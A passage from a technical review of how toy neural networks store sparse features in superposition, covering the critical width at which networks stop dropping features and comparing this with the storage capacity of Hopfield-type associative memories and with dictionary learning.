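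As the networks got wider, $r/n$ rose continuously until it reached 1. It was always above $m/n$, so even the networks that dropped features stored more features than they had dimensions. Ten runs from different random seeds gave almost identical values of $r/n$ and the loss, and training for 50,000 steps did not change the results.

Liu and colleagues had also seen two clusters of vector lengths, but in networks trained with weight decay, which shrinks all vectors. For equally frequent features, the theory below predicts a critical width of only about 9 for their 10,240 features and one active feature. Nearly all their networks were wider than that, so weight decay probably made them drop features. Guo and colleagues used no weight decay in their experiment, so the split comes from the reconstruction loss alone.

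### Choosing how many features to represent

The theory, which Guo and colleagues call the partial random projection approximation, assumes that $r$ features are represented, with equal lengths and equal biases, and that the other $n-r$ are dropped and have no direction. Each dropped feature adds $p/3-p^2/4$ to the loss, regardless of the width. The interference on a represented feature is Gaussian and comes only from the other represented features.

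On average $rp$ represented features are active, so with overlaps at the Welch bound the noise variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{rp}{3}\cdot\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}\approx\frac p3\left(\frac rm-1\right).$$

For a given $r$, the best common length and bias determine the loss per represented feature, $\ell(r)$. The total loss is then

$$L(r)=r\,\ell(r)+(n-r)\left(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\right),$$

and the theory minimises it over $r$ between $m$ and $n$. Guo and colleagues do this numerically and also average over the varying number of active features. If the best $r$ lies below $n$, the network should drop features.

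A formula for the best $r$ follows from the small-noise loss of the symmetric solution. With $r$ features in place of $n$, each represented feature costs about $p^2 r\ln(1/p)/(6m)$, so

$$L(r)\approx\frac{p^2r^2}{6m}\ln\frac1p+(n-r)\frac p3 .$$

The cost of representing features grows as $r^2$, because each additional feature has a loss of its own and also adds noise to all the others. Setting the derivative to zero gives

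$$r=\frac{m}{p\ln(1/p)} .$$

The number of represented features therefore grows in proportion to the width until it reaches $n$, at

$$m^*=k\ln\frac nk .$$

### Where the transition falls

A simpler argument, which Guo and colleagues use to explain the scaling, compares the cost of one represented feature with the cost of one dropped feature. With all $n$ features represented, these are equal when $p^2n\ln(1/p)/(6m)=p/3$, or

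$$m=\frac k2\ln\frac nk .$$

This is half the value obtained by minimising over $r$, because it leaves out the noise that a feature adds to the others. It also uses the small-noise formula where the noise is large. If the length and bias are free, a represented feature's own loss is never higher than a dropped one's, since the network could always set the feature's length to zero. A network drops features because of the noise they add to other features.

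The small-noise formula is inaccurate even at $k\ln(n/k)$. Minimising the Gaussian model's loss numerically, with the number of active features fixed at its average, gives a critical width of about 340 for the main experiment. At that width, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the bias suppresses readings below about 0.55 of full strength. Letting the number of active features vary raises the critical width slightly.

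| Method | Critical width for $n=10{,}000$, $k=50$ |
|---|---|
| Equal cost of one represented and one dropped feature | 132 |
| Small-noise loss minimised over $r$ | 265 |
| Gaussian model minimised numerically | about 340 |
| Trained networks | fully represented from 350 upwards |

The trained networks agree with the numerical version of the theory, while the simple balance gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of more than two. This is only a rough test, because Guo and colleagues extract only the trend of $m^*$ and don't locate the transition precisely.

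They also varied $k$ at fixed $n$. When they divided the width by $k\ln(n/k)$, the transitions for different $k$ fell at about the same point, as the formula predicts.

The constant in front depends on how strongly active features vary. If their strengths have mean $\bar v$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, the small-noise formula gives

$$m^*=\frac{4\sigma_v^2}{\bar v^2+\sigma_v^2}\,k\ln\frac nk .$$

The constant is exactly 1 when feature strengths are uniformly distributed from zero upward. It is smaller when strengths vary less, and zero when all active features are equally strong. The experiments showed the opposite trend, with a larger critical width when strengths varied less. The numerical theory reproduces the experimental trend.

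The formula fails because it includes only the distortion that the negative bias causes. If all active features have strength 1, a higher gain can remove this distortion completely, but only if the cut-off stays below 1. The cut-off is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$ and the noise variance is $k/m$, so the width $m$ must be at least roughly $2k\ln(n/k)$. The required width therefore still scales as $k\ln(n/k)$, but with a constant of about 2 instead of 0.

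The compressed-sensing threshold scales the same way, and Guo and colleagues suggest that full representation stops being worthwhile at the width where a single thresholding step stops working. The two widths can agree only in how they scale. For 0-or-1 features with random directions, the earlier condition for recovering the active set with a threshold of one half was a width of about $8k\ln n$, which is about 3,700 here, roughly ten times the critical width. A network just above the transition therefore represents every feature but recovers many of them poorly.

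### The loss on each side

Substituting the best $r$ into the small-noise loss gives

$$L\approx\frac k3\left(1-\frac{m}{2m^*}\right)\quad\text{for } m<m^*,\qquad L\approx\frac k6\,\frac{m^*}{m}\quad\text{for } m>m^* .$$

Far below the transition, nearly all the loss comes from dropped features. The loss is close to $k/3$ and depends little on the width. Above the transition, the loss equals that of the symmetric solution, so it falls as $1/m$ and grows almost quadratically with $k$. The trained networks followed both patterns.

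At $m^*$ the two expressions have the same value and slope, and only the curvature jumps. The order parameter is $m/m^*$ below the transition and 1 above it, so the transition is continuous in the sense that the order parameter has a kink but no jump. Strictly, the transition is sharp only when $k$ and $m$ are large and much smaller than $n$. The loss at the transition is still half what it would be if every feature were dropped, or about 52 per cent in the main experiment according to the numerical version of the theory.

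In physical systems, the order parameter often fluctuates strongly near a continuous transition. Guo and colleagues looked for such fluctuations across ten random seeds. The spread of $r/n$ increased only mildly just below the transition, and the relative spread of the loss did not peak there.

The formula also predicts that $r/m$ stays constant below the transition, but in the experiment it rose with width and peaked near the transition. This is probably partly because narrow networks represent few features that are active at the same time. At $m=50$, for example, the Gaussian model would represent about 1,500 features, but only about seven would be active in a typical input. That number varies a lot between inputs, which makes large interference more common than the model assumes.

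Above the transition, the predicted loss is slightly too high. To find out why, Guo and colleagues trained networks in which all vectors had to have the same length but could point anywhere. In the fully represented phase, these networks had nearly the same loss, lengths and biases as the unconstrained ones. Their average squared overlap matched the Welch bound, so training could not reduce the noise variance any further, but it had changed the shape of the noise distribution. In wide networks the distribution was skewed, with a thinner positive tail than a Gaussian of the same variance, and only the positive tail gets through the ReLU on inactive outputs. Putting the measured distribution into the theory made the predicted loss match the trained loss. The skew depends mainly on $m/n$ and disappears as $m/n$ goes to zero.

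### Unequal firing rates

Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Guo and colleagues also let feature $i$ fire with probability proportional to $i^{-\epsilon}$, keeping the average number of active features fixed. Frequent features were more likely to be represented, and the rarest were the last to get a direction. A larger $\epsilon$ raised the critical width and lowered the loss.

The critical width rises because rare features are harder to represent efficiently. The benefit of representing a feature and the noise it adds to the others are both proportional to its firing rate. But a rare feature's output must stay inactive on almost every input, which requires a more negative bias and increases the loss per firing. Guo and colleagues adapt the theory by representing the $r$ most frequent features and dropping the rest, which captures the trend of the critical width.

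It doesn't explain the lower loss. If the represented features all have the same noise, the small-noise formula depends only on the average firing rate. The trained networks instead gave frequent features more room, as measured by the leverage score of the normalised vectors. For a nearly tight frame, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the others add up to about

$$\frac1{h_i}-1,$$

where $h_i$ is its leverage. A network with $\epsilon=0.2$, $k=10$ and $m=1000$ satisfied this relation closely for every feature. More leverage therefore means less noise.

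Guo and colleagues study small differences in firing rate by expanding the loss around the solution for equal features, with the total leverage fixed at $m$. At all the parameters they tested, a feature that fires more often than average gets more leverage, a shorter vector and a less negative bias. Its noise is lower, so its output needs less filtering and its vector has less bias to compensate for. The total loss falls by an amount proportional to the sum of squared deviations from the average firing rate.

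The trained networks changed in the predicted directions but by smaller amounts. At $\epsilon=0.2$ the most frequent feature fires five times as often as the average one, so the differences in frequency aren't small. The calculation also spreads each feature's overlaps evenly over all the others, whereas trained networks tend to keep the overlaps among frequent features small and similar in size.

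The transition disappears when the firing rates differ too much. In runs with $k=1$ and $\epsilon=2$, the lengths varied smoothly from feature to feature even in narrow networks, with no separate group of dropped features. Empirically, the two-group description works up to $\epsilon$ of about 1.

Correlations can also move the transition. In another set of runs, all features had the same firing rate, but the number active at once had a higher or lower variance than it would for independent features. The critical width increased with this variance, as did the loss at widths above the transition. Below the transition, the loss hardly changed, because the loss from dropping a feature depends only on how often it fires.

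### Where the symmetric solution fails

If $p$ is fixed and $n$ grows, the critical width grows in proportion to $n$, and the boundary stays at

$$\frac{m^*}{n}=p\ln\frac1p .$$

The symmetric solution of Cowsik and colleagues should therefore stop being optimal below this ratio, even for infinitely many features. For example, at $p=0.005$ and $m/n=0.01$, the best symmetric solution in the Gaussian model removes about 5 per cent of the loss that results from dropping every feature. Representing 29 per cent of the features and dropping the rest removes about 14 per cent. This comparison doesn't depend on $n$, and it holds whether or not the two-group arrangement is itself optimal.

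Cowsik and colleagues found uneven diagonal entries at $n=128$ when $p$ and $m/n$ were both small. Dropped features would produce this unevenness because their diagonal entries are zero, so part of the uneven region may well lie below the boundary. At $p=0.02$, for example, the small-noise formula gives a critical width of about 10 for $n=128$.

However, two things suggest that partial representation isn't the main cause. First, the boundary isn't confined to small $p$, since the formula already puts it at $m/n=0.23$ when $p=0.1$. Second, the unevenness of a partially represented network shouldn't fade with $n$. If half the features have a diagonal entry of $a$ and the rest have zero, the variance is $a^2/4$ at any size, but Cowsik and colleagues saw the variation shrink as $n$ rose to 8192. This fits their own explanation that the variation comes from small network size. At $n=128$ and $p=0.02$,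 fewer than three features are active on average and the interference is far from Gaussian.

The results still conflict at large $n$. Cowsik and colleagues report that symmetry emerges throughout their diagram, but Guo and colleagues found clear splitting at $n=10{,}000$, only slightly larger than 8192. Unlike Guo and colleagues, Cowsik and colleagues trained separate encoding and decoding matrices, but the noise bound is the same for both kinds of network.

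A more likely reason is the stopping rule. Cowsik and colleagues ended each run after the first stretch of 100 batches without improvement. Random starting weights are symmetric across features on average, so a run that stops early can look symmetric even if a split would lower the loss. The benefit of splitting can also be modest. At $p=0.1$ and $m/n=0.1$, the Gaussian model removes about 18 per cent of the loss when some features are dropped and 13 per cent when none are. Longer training at $n=8192$, below the predicted boundary, would show whether the symmetric networks had converged.

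### Short training that looks like superposition

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a case where stopping training too early gave a wrong diagram. The networks had 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features, with three random seeds per setting. With 20 features, superposition is unnecessary because 20 perpendicular unit directions reconstruct every input exactly. After 1,500 training steps, however, about 8 per cent of the features appeared to be in superposition at $p=0.05$, and about 82 per cent at $p=0.01$. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero.

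Bal's explanation is that a rare feature appears in few batches, so its weights receive few useful updates. The wrong geometry may also barely raise the loss. At $p=0.01$, representing two features as an opposite pair when each could have had its own dimension adds only $p^2/3$, or about 0.00003, to the loss. Dropping one feature adds a hundred times as much. A network can therefore have a very low loss and still be far from the right geometry, and this is most likely in the sparsest part of a diagram.

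The check with 20 features works because the right answer is known. In the rest of such a diagram, an experimenter has to rely on longer runs and different starting points. The measure of superposition needs checking as well. Bal's printed formula for the share of a dimension is

$$\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j(w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

which is feature capacity divided by the squared length. It can equal 1 even for a vector of negligible length. Bal's table accordingly gives every feature a dimension of its own when 160 features that are always active share 20 dimensions. This is impossible, since capacities can't total more than 20.

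With 160 features at $p=0.01$, the same formula gave Bal values of about 0.08 for every feature, but the squared lengths were about 1.40. Bal called this a "diffuse sharing" regime. Multiplying the two numbers gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the $20/160=0.125$ that each feature has in a tight frame of equal lengths. The network's width of 20 is also well above the estimated critical width of about 7. This regime therefore looks like full representation, which the formula may have obscured. The large-system theory is only a rough guide here, though, because only 1.6 features are active on average.

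The experiment of Guo and colleagues is less vulnerable to short training. With 10,000 inputs per batch and $p=0.005$, each feature is active in about 50 inputs per step. Every vector also starts at length 1, so the dropped group can't be left over from the starting weights, and a run that ended too early would tend to show too many represented features.

Longer training can't rule out every error, though. Guo and colleagues report that dropped features usually end with a negative bias, although a positive one would be slightly better. The feature's own output then provides no gradient that would restore it, as with the switched-off sixth feature in the trained pentagons. A feature dropped early in training could therefore stay dropped at a width where the best network would represent it. Training networks on both sides of the transition, each starting from partial representation, would show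 how much this shifts the measured boundary.

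## Associative memories that store sparse patterns

The critical width of the toy model depends on the sparsity multiplied by its logarithm. Physicists found nearly the same expression in the 1980s when they studied how many patterns an associative memory can store. An associative memory is a network of simple neurons that can complete a memorised pattern from a damaged copy.

### Dense patterns in a Hopfield network

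John Hopfield's model of 1982 has $N$ neurons whose states $s_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$, with a weight between every two of them. Its task is to store $P$ patterns, each a list of $N$ random signs $\xi_i^\mu$. The Hebb rule sets the weights to

$$J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^\mu\xi_j^\mu ,$$

so two neurons that agree in most patterns get a positive weight. Recall starts from a damaged pattern and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of its total input, $\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}s_j$. No such update can raise the energy $-\tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}s_is_j$, so the network settles in a local minimum.

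Suppose the network is exactly in pattern 1. The input to neuron $i$ is then $\xi_i^1$ plus crosstalk from the other patterns, which is a sum of about $PN$ random signs divided by $N$. The crosstalk's variance is the load, $\alpha=P/N$. Hopfield used a Gaussian estimate of this kind to predict a capacity of about 0.14 patterns per neuron, with 0.4 per cent of the neurons wrong, as Stojnic (2024) recounts in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*.

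That estimate covers only the first update. Wrong neurons add to the crosstalk in the next one, which can make more neurons wrong. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated where the network finally settles. Let $c$ be the overlap between the settled state and the stored pattern, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For large $N$ they found

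$$c=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\alpha R}}\right),\qquad R=\frac1{(1-C)^2},\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha R}}\;e^{-c^2/(2\alpha R)},$$

where $R$ is the factor by which settling amplifies the variance of the crosstalk. Above $\alpha=0.138$ the only solution is $c=0$. Just below it, $c$ is 0.967, so about 1.5 per cent of the neurons are wrong. The overlap therefore drops to zero in one jump, and the network loses all its patterns together.

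Error-free recall is possible only for $P$ below about $N/(2\ln N)$, because each of the $N$ neurons has a roughly $e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$ chance of being wrong. For 10,000 neurons, this limit is about 540 patterns instead of 1,380.

### Sparse patterns and the covariance rule

When only a small fraction $f$ of the neurons is active in each pattern, the plain Hebb rule fails because any two patterns share nearly all their inactive neurons. According to *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity*, the number of retrievable patterns is below $1+a^{-2}$, where $a=2f-1$ is the average neuron state on the $\pm1$ scale. At $f=0.01$, the network can retrieve at most two patterns. Subtracting the average $a$ from each pattern before computing the weights fixes this problem.

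Tsodyks and Feigel'man (1988) analysed a rule of this kind for neurons with states 0 and 1. Write $\eta_i^\mu$ for the state of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. The covariance rule is

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{Nf(1-f)}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}(\eta_i^\mu-f)(\eta_j^\mu-f),$$

and a neuron becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

When the network is again in pattern 1, that pattern's term in the weights gives each active neuron an input of $1-f$ and each inactive one an input of $-f$, so the two groups' inputs differ by 1. Each other pattern adds noise equal to the product of $\eta_i^\mu-f$ and a sum over the $fN$ active neurons. These factors have variances $f(1-f)$ and $fN\cdot f(1-f)$. After division by $N^2f^2(1-f)^2$, each pattern contributes a variance of $f/N$, so the total noise variance is $\alpha f$.

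False activations have to be much rarer than true ones. The noise variance is $\alpha$ times the fraction of neurons that are active for any reason, so if false activations became as common as true ones, the noise variance would double and cause still more of them. With Gaussian noise this requires

$$e^{-\theta^2/(2\alpha f)}<f,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha<\frac{\theta^2}{2f\ln(1/f)} .$$

A higher threshold allows more patterns, but it can't exceed 1, because that is roughly the input of an active neuron. As $f$ tends to zero, the best threshold tends to 1 and the capacity to

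$$\alpha_c\simeq\frac1{2f\ln(1/f)} .$$

At $f=0.01$ the formula gives about 11 patterns per neuron, nearly eighty times the dense capacity. However, the noise at that load has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a threshold of 1 would silence about half of the neurons that should be active. Feng and Brunel (2021), in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*, derive a correction for finite $f$. With this correction, the best threshold is about 0.61 and the capacity is about 4 patterns per neuron. The correction shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/f)}$, so the capacity approaches the limiting formula extremely slowly as $f$ decreases.

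In practice the constant multiplying $1/(f\ln(1/f))$ is therefore well below $1/2$. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) gives typical values of 0.1 to 0.2, and Feng and Brunel's correction at $f=0.01$ corresponds to 0.19. In the benchmark, the same expression also fits the simulated capacities of seven learning rules well, with a different constant for each rule.

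A sparse pattern contains less information than a dense one, so counting patterns overstates the gain from sparsity. At $f=0.01$, a pattern carries 0.08 bits per neuron. In the sparse limit, the covariance rule stores $1/(2\ln2)\approx0.72$ bits per weight, compared with 0.14 for the Hopfield network at $\alpha=0.138$. Feng and Brunel also studied a version that keeps only the sign of each weight. For large networks, this has the same effect as adding Gaussian noise to the weights, and it reduces the sparse capacity by a factor of $\pi/2$.

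### Willshaw's memory with binary weights

The Willshaw model is simpler still. A weight is 1 if at least one stored pattern activates both of its neurons, and 0 otherwise. After $P$ patterns, the fraction of weights equal to 1 is

$$g=1-(1-f^2)^P\approx1-e^{-Pf^2}.$$

When the network receives a stored pattern with $M=fN$ active neurons, a neuron fires only if all $M$ of its weights from those neurons are 1. Every neuron in the pattern fires, and any other neuron fires with probability of about $g^M$, so there will be few false activations among $N$ neurons if $M$ is at least $\ln N/\ln(1/g)$. A pattern can therefore be very sparse, with a number of active neurons that grows only logarithmically with $N$.

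To leading order, each pattern carries $M\log_2N$ bits. Multiplying by $P=-\ln(1-g)N^2/M^2$ and dividing by the $N^2$ weights gives

$$\frac{\ln(1-g)\,\ln g}{\ln2}\ \text{bits per weight}.$$

The maximum, $\ln2\approx0.69$ bits, occurs at $g=1/2$, where half the weights are 1. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel recover this value in *Memory capacity of networks with stochastic binary synapses* when they require a randomly chosen pattern to be exactly stable with probability approaching 1. If every pattern must be exactly stable, the capacity falls to $\ln(2)/3\approx0.23$. The number of patterns grows almost as $N^2$, so there are about $N^3$ chances of a false activation instead of $N$, and each pattern needs three times as many active neurons.

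Dubreuil and colleagues find that finite size greatly reduces capacity, even in networks with tens of thousands of neurons. They also warn that a Gaussian approximation of the inputs is poor for such sparse patterns, because errors happen far out in the tail of the distribution. The Gaussian model of interference has the same weakness when few features are active.

### The best possible weights

The rules so far are particular recipes. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner asked how many patterns the best possible weights could store. If $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ can differ, each neuron presents a separate problem. Collect the $N$ incoming weights of one neuron in a vector $J$ with squared length $N$. For dense patterns, every pattern $\mu$ requires

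$$\frac{\xi_i^\mu}{\sqrt N}\sum_jJ_j\xi_j^\mu>\kappa ,$$

where a positive margin $\kappa$ gives the memory some tolerance to damage. Each requirement removes part of the sphere on which $J$ lies. Let $\Theta$ be the fraction of the sphere that satisfies all of them. Gardner's idea was to find the load at which this volume typically shrinks to nothing.

Averaging $\Theta$ itself doesn't give this load. At $\kappa=0$ each pattern excludes half of the sphere, so the average is $2^{-P}$ for every $P$. Beyond capacity, rare sets of patterns that still have solutions keep it above zero. The average of $\ln\Theta$ describes the typical volume, but it is much harder to compute.

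The replica method gets round the difficulty with the identity

$$\ln\Theta=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{\Theta^s-1}{s}.$$

When $s$ is a whole number, $\Theta^s$ is the volume available to $s$ copies of the weights, called replicas, that all satisfy the same requirements. Averaging this volume over the random patterns leaves an expression that depends only on the overlaps $q_{ab}=J^a\cdot J^b/N$ between pairs of replicas, and for large $N$ a single set of overlaps dominates. The last step is to continue the result from whole numbers to $s=0$, which has no general mathematical justification and requires a guess about the overlaps. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that all pairs have the same overlap $q$.

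With this guess, Gardner obtained

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb E\ln\Theta\;\to\;\min_{0\le q\le1}\left[\alpha\,\mathbb E\ln H\!\left(\frac{u\sqrt q+\kappa}{\sqrt{1-q}}\right)+\frac{q}{2(1-q)}+\frac12\ln(1-q)\right],$$

where $u$ is a standard normal variable and $H(x)$ is the probability that such a variable exceeds $x$. The value of $q$ at the minimum is the overlap between two typical solutions. As the load rises, the solutions crowd together and $q$ approaches 1. The bracket is then approximately

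$$\frac{1}{2(1-q)}\Big(1-\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u+\kappa)^2\big]\Big),$$

which goes to minus infinity once the expression in parentheses is negative. The capacity is therefore

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u+\kappa)^2\big]} .$$

With no margin it equals 2, more than fourteen times the capacity of the Hebb rule. A margin of 1 lowers it to 0.52.

For sparse patterns, the neuron also needs a threshold. Let it lie $v$ standard deviations above the neuron's average input. In the fraction $f$ of patterns that should activate the neuron, the input must be above the threshold, and in the rest it must be below. With zero margin, the capacity is then given by

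$$\frac1{\alpha_c}=\min_v\Big\{f\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)^2\big]+(1-f)\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

As $f$ tends to zero, the best $v$ grows as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/f)}$, and the first term, about $fv^2$, dominates. The capacity is then $1/(2f\ln(1/f))$, the same as the limit of the covariance rule. So when patterns are sparse enough, the covariance rule, which simply stores each pattern independently, is as good as any choice of weights.

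At $f=0.01$, the optimal capacity and the covariance rule's capacity are still far from their common limit of 11. The full formula gives $v\approx1.72$ and an optimal capacity of about 19, while the rule's capacity is below 11. Feng and Brunel put the rule's capacity at around a third of the optimum, and their corrected formula suggests a somewhat smaller share.

### Which capacities have proofs

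Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, derived Gardner's result without replicas. His cavity method adds one pattern to a large system, then one weight, and requires the system's statistics to stay the same. This shows that replica symmetry physically means that different weights are only weakly correlated across the set of solutions, as are the margins by which the network satisfies different patterns.

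For weights on a sphere, the solutions form a convex set. Shcherbina and Tirozzi's *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* uses this convexity to prove that the correlations do vanish, and from that proves Gardner's formula at every load. The theorem assumes balanced $\pm1$ patterns, so it doesn't cover the sparse limit.

Binary weights, $J_j=\pm1$, are much harder because the set of solutions isn't convex. Replica symmetry puts the dense capacity at $4/\pi\approx1.27$, but the capacity can't exceed 1. There are $2^N$ weight vectors and each pattern excludes half of them on average, so almost no set of more than $N$ patterns has a solution. Krauth and Mézard found a corrected value of about 0.833. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gives a short proof that the capacity is at most 0.847, and *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) describes Krauth and Mézard's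 value as now established.

The Hopfield capacity has less support. Amit and colleagues point out that their replica-symmetric solution has a slightly negative entropy at zero temperature, which is impossible for neurons with two states. Allowing replica symmetry to break raises the capacity only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Stojnic obtains both numbers with a different technique, but the best earlier rigorous lower bound that he lists is 0.113. The threshold argument for the covariance rule is also heuristic because it treats the inputs as Gaussian. However, Feng and Brunel's replica calculation gives the same sparse limit and agrees with their simulations of 4,000 neurons.

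### Graded patterns

Cohen and Lengyel (2025), in *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks*, extended Gardner's calculation to neurons with graded firing rates. If no firing rate is exactly zero, the replica-symmetric capacity is one pattern per neuron, regardless of the rate distribution or the details of the activation function. This is because a neuron needs one particular input to reproduce an exact rate, so each pattern imposes one equation on the neuron's $N$ weights. Binary patterns impose only inequalities, which is why twice as many fit. A silent neuron likewise needs only an input below its threshold, so the capacity for sparse graded patterns depends on how many neurons are silent.

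A pattern that is a fixed point is still useless for recall if small disturbances grow. For weights of the smallest possible size, Cohen and Lengyel find a critical load for stability that is lower than the capacity. Nearly all stored patterns are stable below this load and unstable above it. Unlike the capacity, it depends on the activation function and on how much the rates vary. Simulations with 512 neurons showed both transitions.

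### How far patterns resemble features

The noise calculations for memories and toy models have the same form:

| Associative memory | Toy model |
|---|---|
| $P$ stored patterns | $n$ feature directions |
| $N$ neurons | $m$ hidden dimensions |
| fraction $f$ of neurons active in a pattern | fraction $p$ of features active in an input |
| crosstalk with variance $fP/N$ | interference with variance $pn/m$ |
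| firing threshold | negative bias |

The table gives the interference variance for random directions and features that are 0 or 1. With these substitutions, the memory's sparse capacity becomes $n/m=1/(2p\ln(1/p))$, half the ratio at which the toy model begins to drop features. The logarithm arises in both because the inactive units, which far outnumber the active ones, must stay silent.

But in the memory, every stored pattern adds a little noise through crosstalk, although the network is recalling only one. Only the $k$ active features interfere in the toy model, and the network has to represent all of them at once. A Hopfield network can settle into a mixture of patterns, but this counts as an error. Amit and colleagues find that equal mixtures of three patterns are stable only below a load of about 0.03.

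Sparsity also plays a different role in the two models. In the memory, $f$ describes how sparse the stored vectors are, whereas in the toy model $p$ describes how often a feature occurs, and the feature directions can be dense. The memory's threshold acts on each neuron of a pattern, but the toy model's bias acts on the output of a whole feature. In these respects, a neuron in the memory resembles a feature in the toy model, and a stored pattern resembles a complete input. The memory then has to reproduce only $P$ particular inputs, while the toy model has to reproduce nearly any sparse combination of features.

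The memory is also limited by a different resource, the roughly $N^2$ weights in which it stores arbitrary patterns. In the toy model, the feature directions are learned during training, and the limit is the $m$ numbers in the hidden vector.

The associative memory updates its state repeatedly, so errors can build up from one update to the next, whereas the toy model computes its output in one step. The toy model's order parameter changes continuously at the transition to full representation, but the overlap in a Hopfield network jumps.

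Stojnic notes that if the energy function contains the $d$-th power of the overlap with each pattern instead of the square, the number of stored patterns can grow as $N^{d-1}$. The input to a neuron then involves the overlaps raised to the power $d-1$. Autoencoders whose outputs are an odd power $q$ have a similar limit of about $m^q$ features. With exponential interactions, the memory's capacity can be exponential in $N$. Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) note in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* that one such network is closely related to the attention mechanism in language models.

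### When the patterns are made of features

Negri and colleagues' own model brings features into the Hopfield network directly. It has $D$ features, each a random vector of $N$ signs $f_{ki}$, and builds each pattern by mixing them:

$$\xi_i^\nu=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}c_{\nu k}f_{ki}\right),$$

with random Gaussian coefficients $c_{\nu k}$. The network stores the patterns with the ordinary Hebb rule and never receives the features themselves.

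A replica calculation gives three phases. With few patterns, the network can recall them, though its capacity is below 0.138 because they are correlated. With more patterns it loses them, and its stable states resemble neither patterns nor features. If $D/N$ is below 0.138 and the number of patterns keeps growing, the features themselves become stable states, with a sudden jump in the overlap. The reason is that averaging over very many patterns makes the weights proportional to

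$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}f_{ki}f_{kj},$$

which is the Hebb rule applied to the features. The ordinary Hopfield limit then applies to $D$ instead of $P$. Simulations agreed well with the predicted jump at $D/N=0.03$. For the recall of patterns, the replica-symmetric solution again has a negative entropy, so that boundary is approximate.

*Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) studies the model deeper in the phase where features are stable. As the number of stored patterns grows, mixtures of the learned features also become stable. Such mixtures are spurious memories in an ordinary Hopfield network, but here they allow the network to generalise, because they can represent new patterns built from the same features as well as the stored ones.

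This is closer to a network that combines features, but it isn't superposition, because there must be fewer than 0.138 features per neuron. The mixtures also aren't sparse, since every coefficient is nonzero. Its main contribution is about how a network can learn feature directions from examples alone. The toy model doesn't have to do this because it receives each feature as a separate input.

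## Learning the feature directions from data

Suppose that we see only hidden vectors and have to work out both the feature directions and the features active in each vector. This is the dictionary-learning problem. Put $P$ hidden vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Y$. Then

$$Y=WX+\text{noise},$$

where $W$ holds the $n$ unknown directions in $m$ dimensions, and each column of $X$ is the unknown sparse list of feature strengths behind one hidden vector. How many samples does it take to find $W$ and $X$?

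Most statistical-physics papers on this question use the same random model. The entries of $W$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$. Each entry of $X$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and standard normal otherwise, so active features can be negative, unlike in the toy model. The numbers $n$, $m$ and $P$ grow at fixed ratios while $p$ stays fixed, so $k$ is proportional to $m$.

The product $WX$ alone doesn't determine $W$ and $X$, because $WU^{-1}$ and $UX$ have the same product for any invertible matrix $U$. Requiring $X$ to be sparse removes nearly all of this freedom, since $UX$ is usually not sparse. One can still reorder the features, or reverse a direction together with its strengths, but neither matters in practice. But if $p=1$, $X$ is fully Gaussian and every rotation of the factors is equally plausible, so no number of samples is enough to determine the directions.

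### Counting equations and unknowns

Without noise, the data provide $mP$ numbers. The unknowns are the $mn$ entries of $W$ and about $pnP$ nonzero entries of $X$. Exact recovery therefore requires $mP\ge mn+pnP$, or

$$P\;\ge\;\frac{m}{m-k}\,n .$$

The bound counts only continuous unknowns, so it leaves out the positions of the nonzero entries, which are discrete. If $m\le k$, no number of samples is enough. With $n=1000$, $m=100$ and $k=10$, the bound is 1,111 samples.

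This is only a lower bound, and early guarantees of success required far more samples. Sakata and Kabashima (2012), in *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning*, cite a proof that $W$ is unique if $P$ exceeds $(k+1)\binom nk$ and $k$ is small enough. In the example, that is about $3\times10^{24}$ samples. Their own replica calculation suggested that a number of samples proportional to $n$ is typically enough when $m/n$ is large enough for the given sparsity.

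They considered a learner that fixes the number of nonzero entries in $X$ and minimises the squared error. To measure success, they used the overlaps between the true matrices and the estimates $\hat W$ and $\hat X$. In the scaling used here, these are

$$q_W=\frac1m\sum_{a,i}W_{ai}\hat W_{ai},\qquad q_X=\frac1{nP}\sum_{i,l}X_{il}\hat X_{il}.$$

Both are zero if the learner has found nothing. With perfect recovery, $q_W=1$ and $q_X=p$.

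The calculation gave one solution with perfect overlaps and one with zero overlaps. For $m=n/2$ and $p=0.1$, the counting bound is $P=1.25n$. As $P$ rises past this value, the number of independent ways to change $W$ and $X$ slightly around the perfect solution without changing their product drops from order $n^2$ to order $n$, a negligible share of the unknowns. Sakata and Kabashima confirmed this drop numerically.

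The trouble is that a learner who has found nothing may still fit the data perfectly, because it can choose which entries of $X$ to make nonzero. This stops only when

$$\frac Pn>\frac{m/n}{\big(\sqrt{m/n}-\sqrt{\theta}\big)^2},$$

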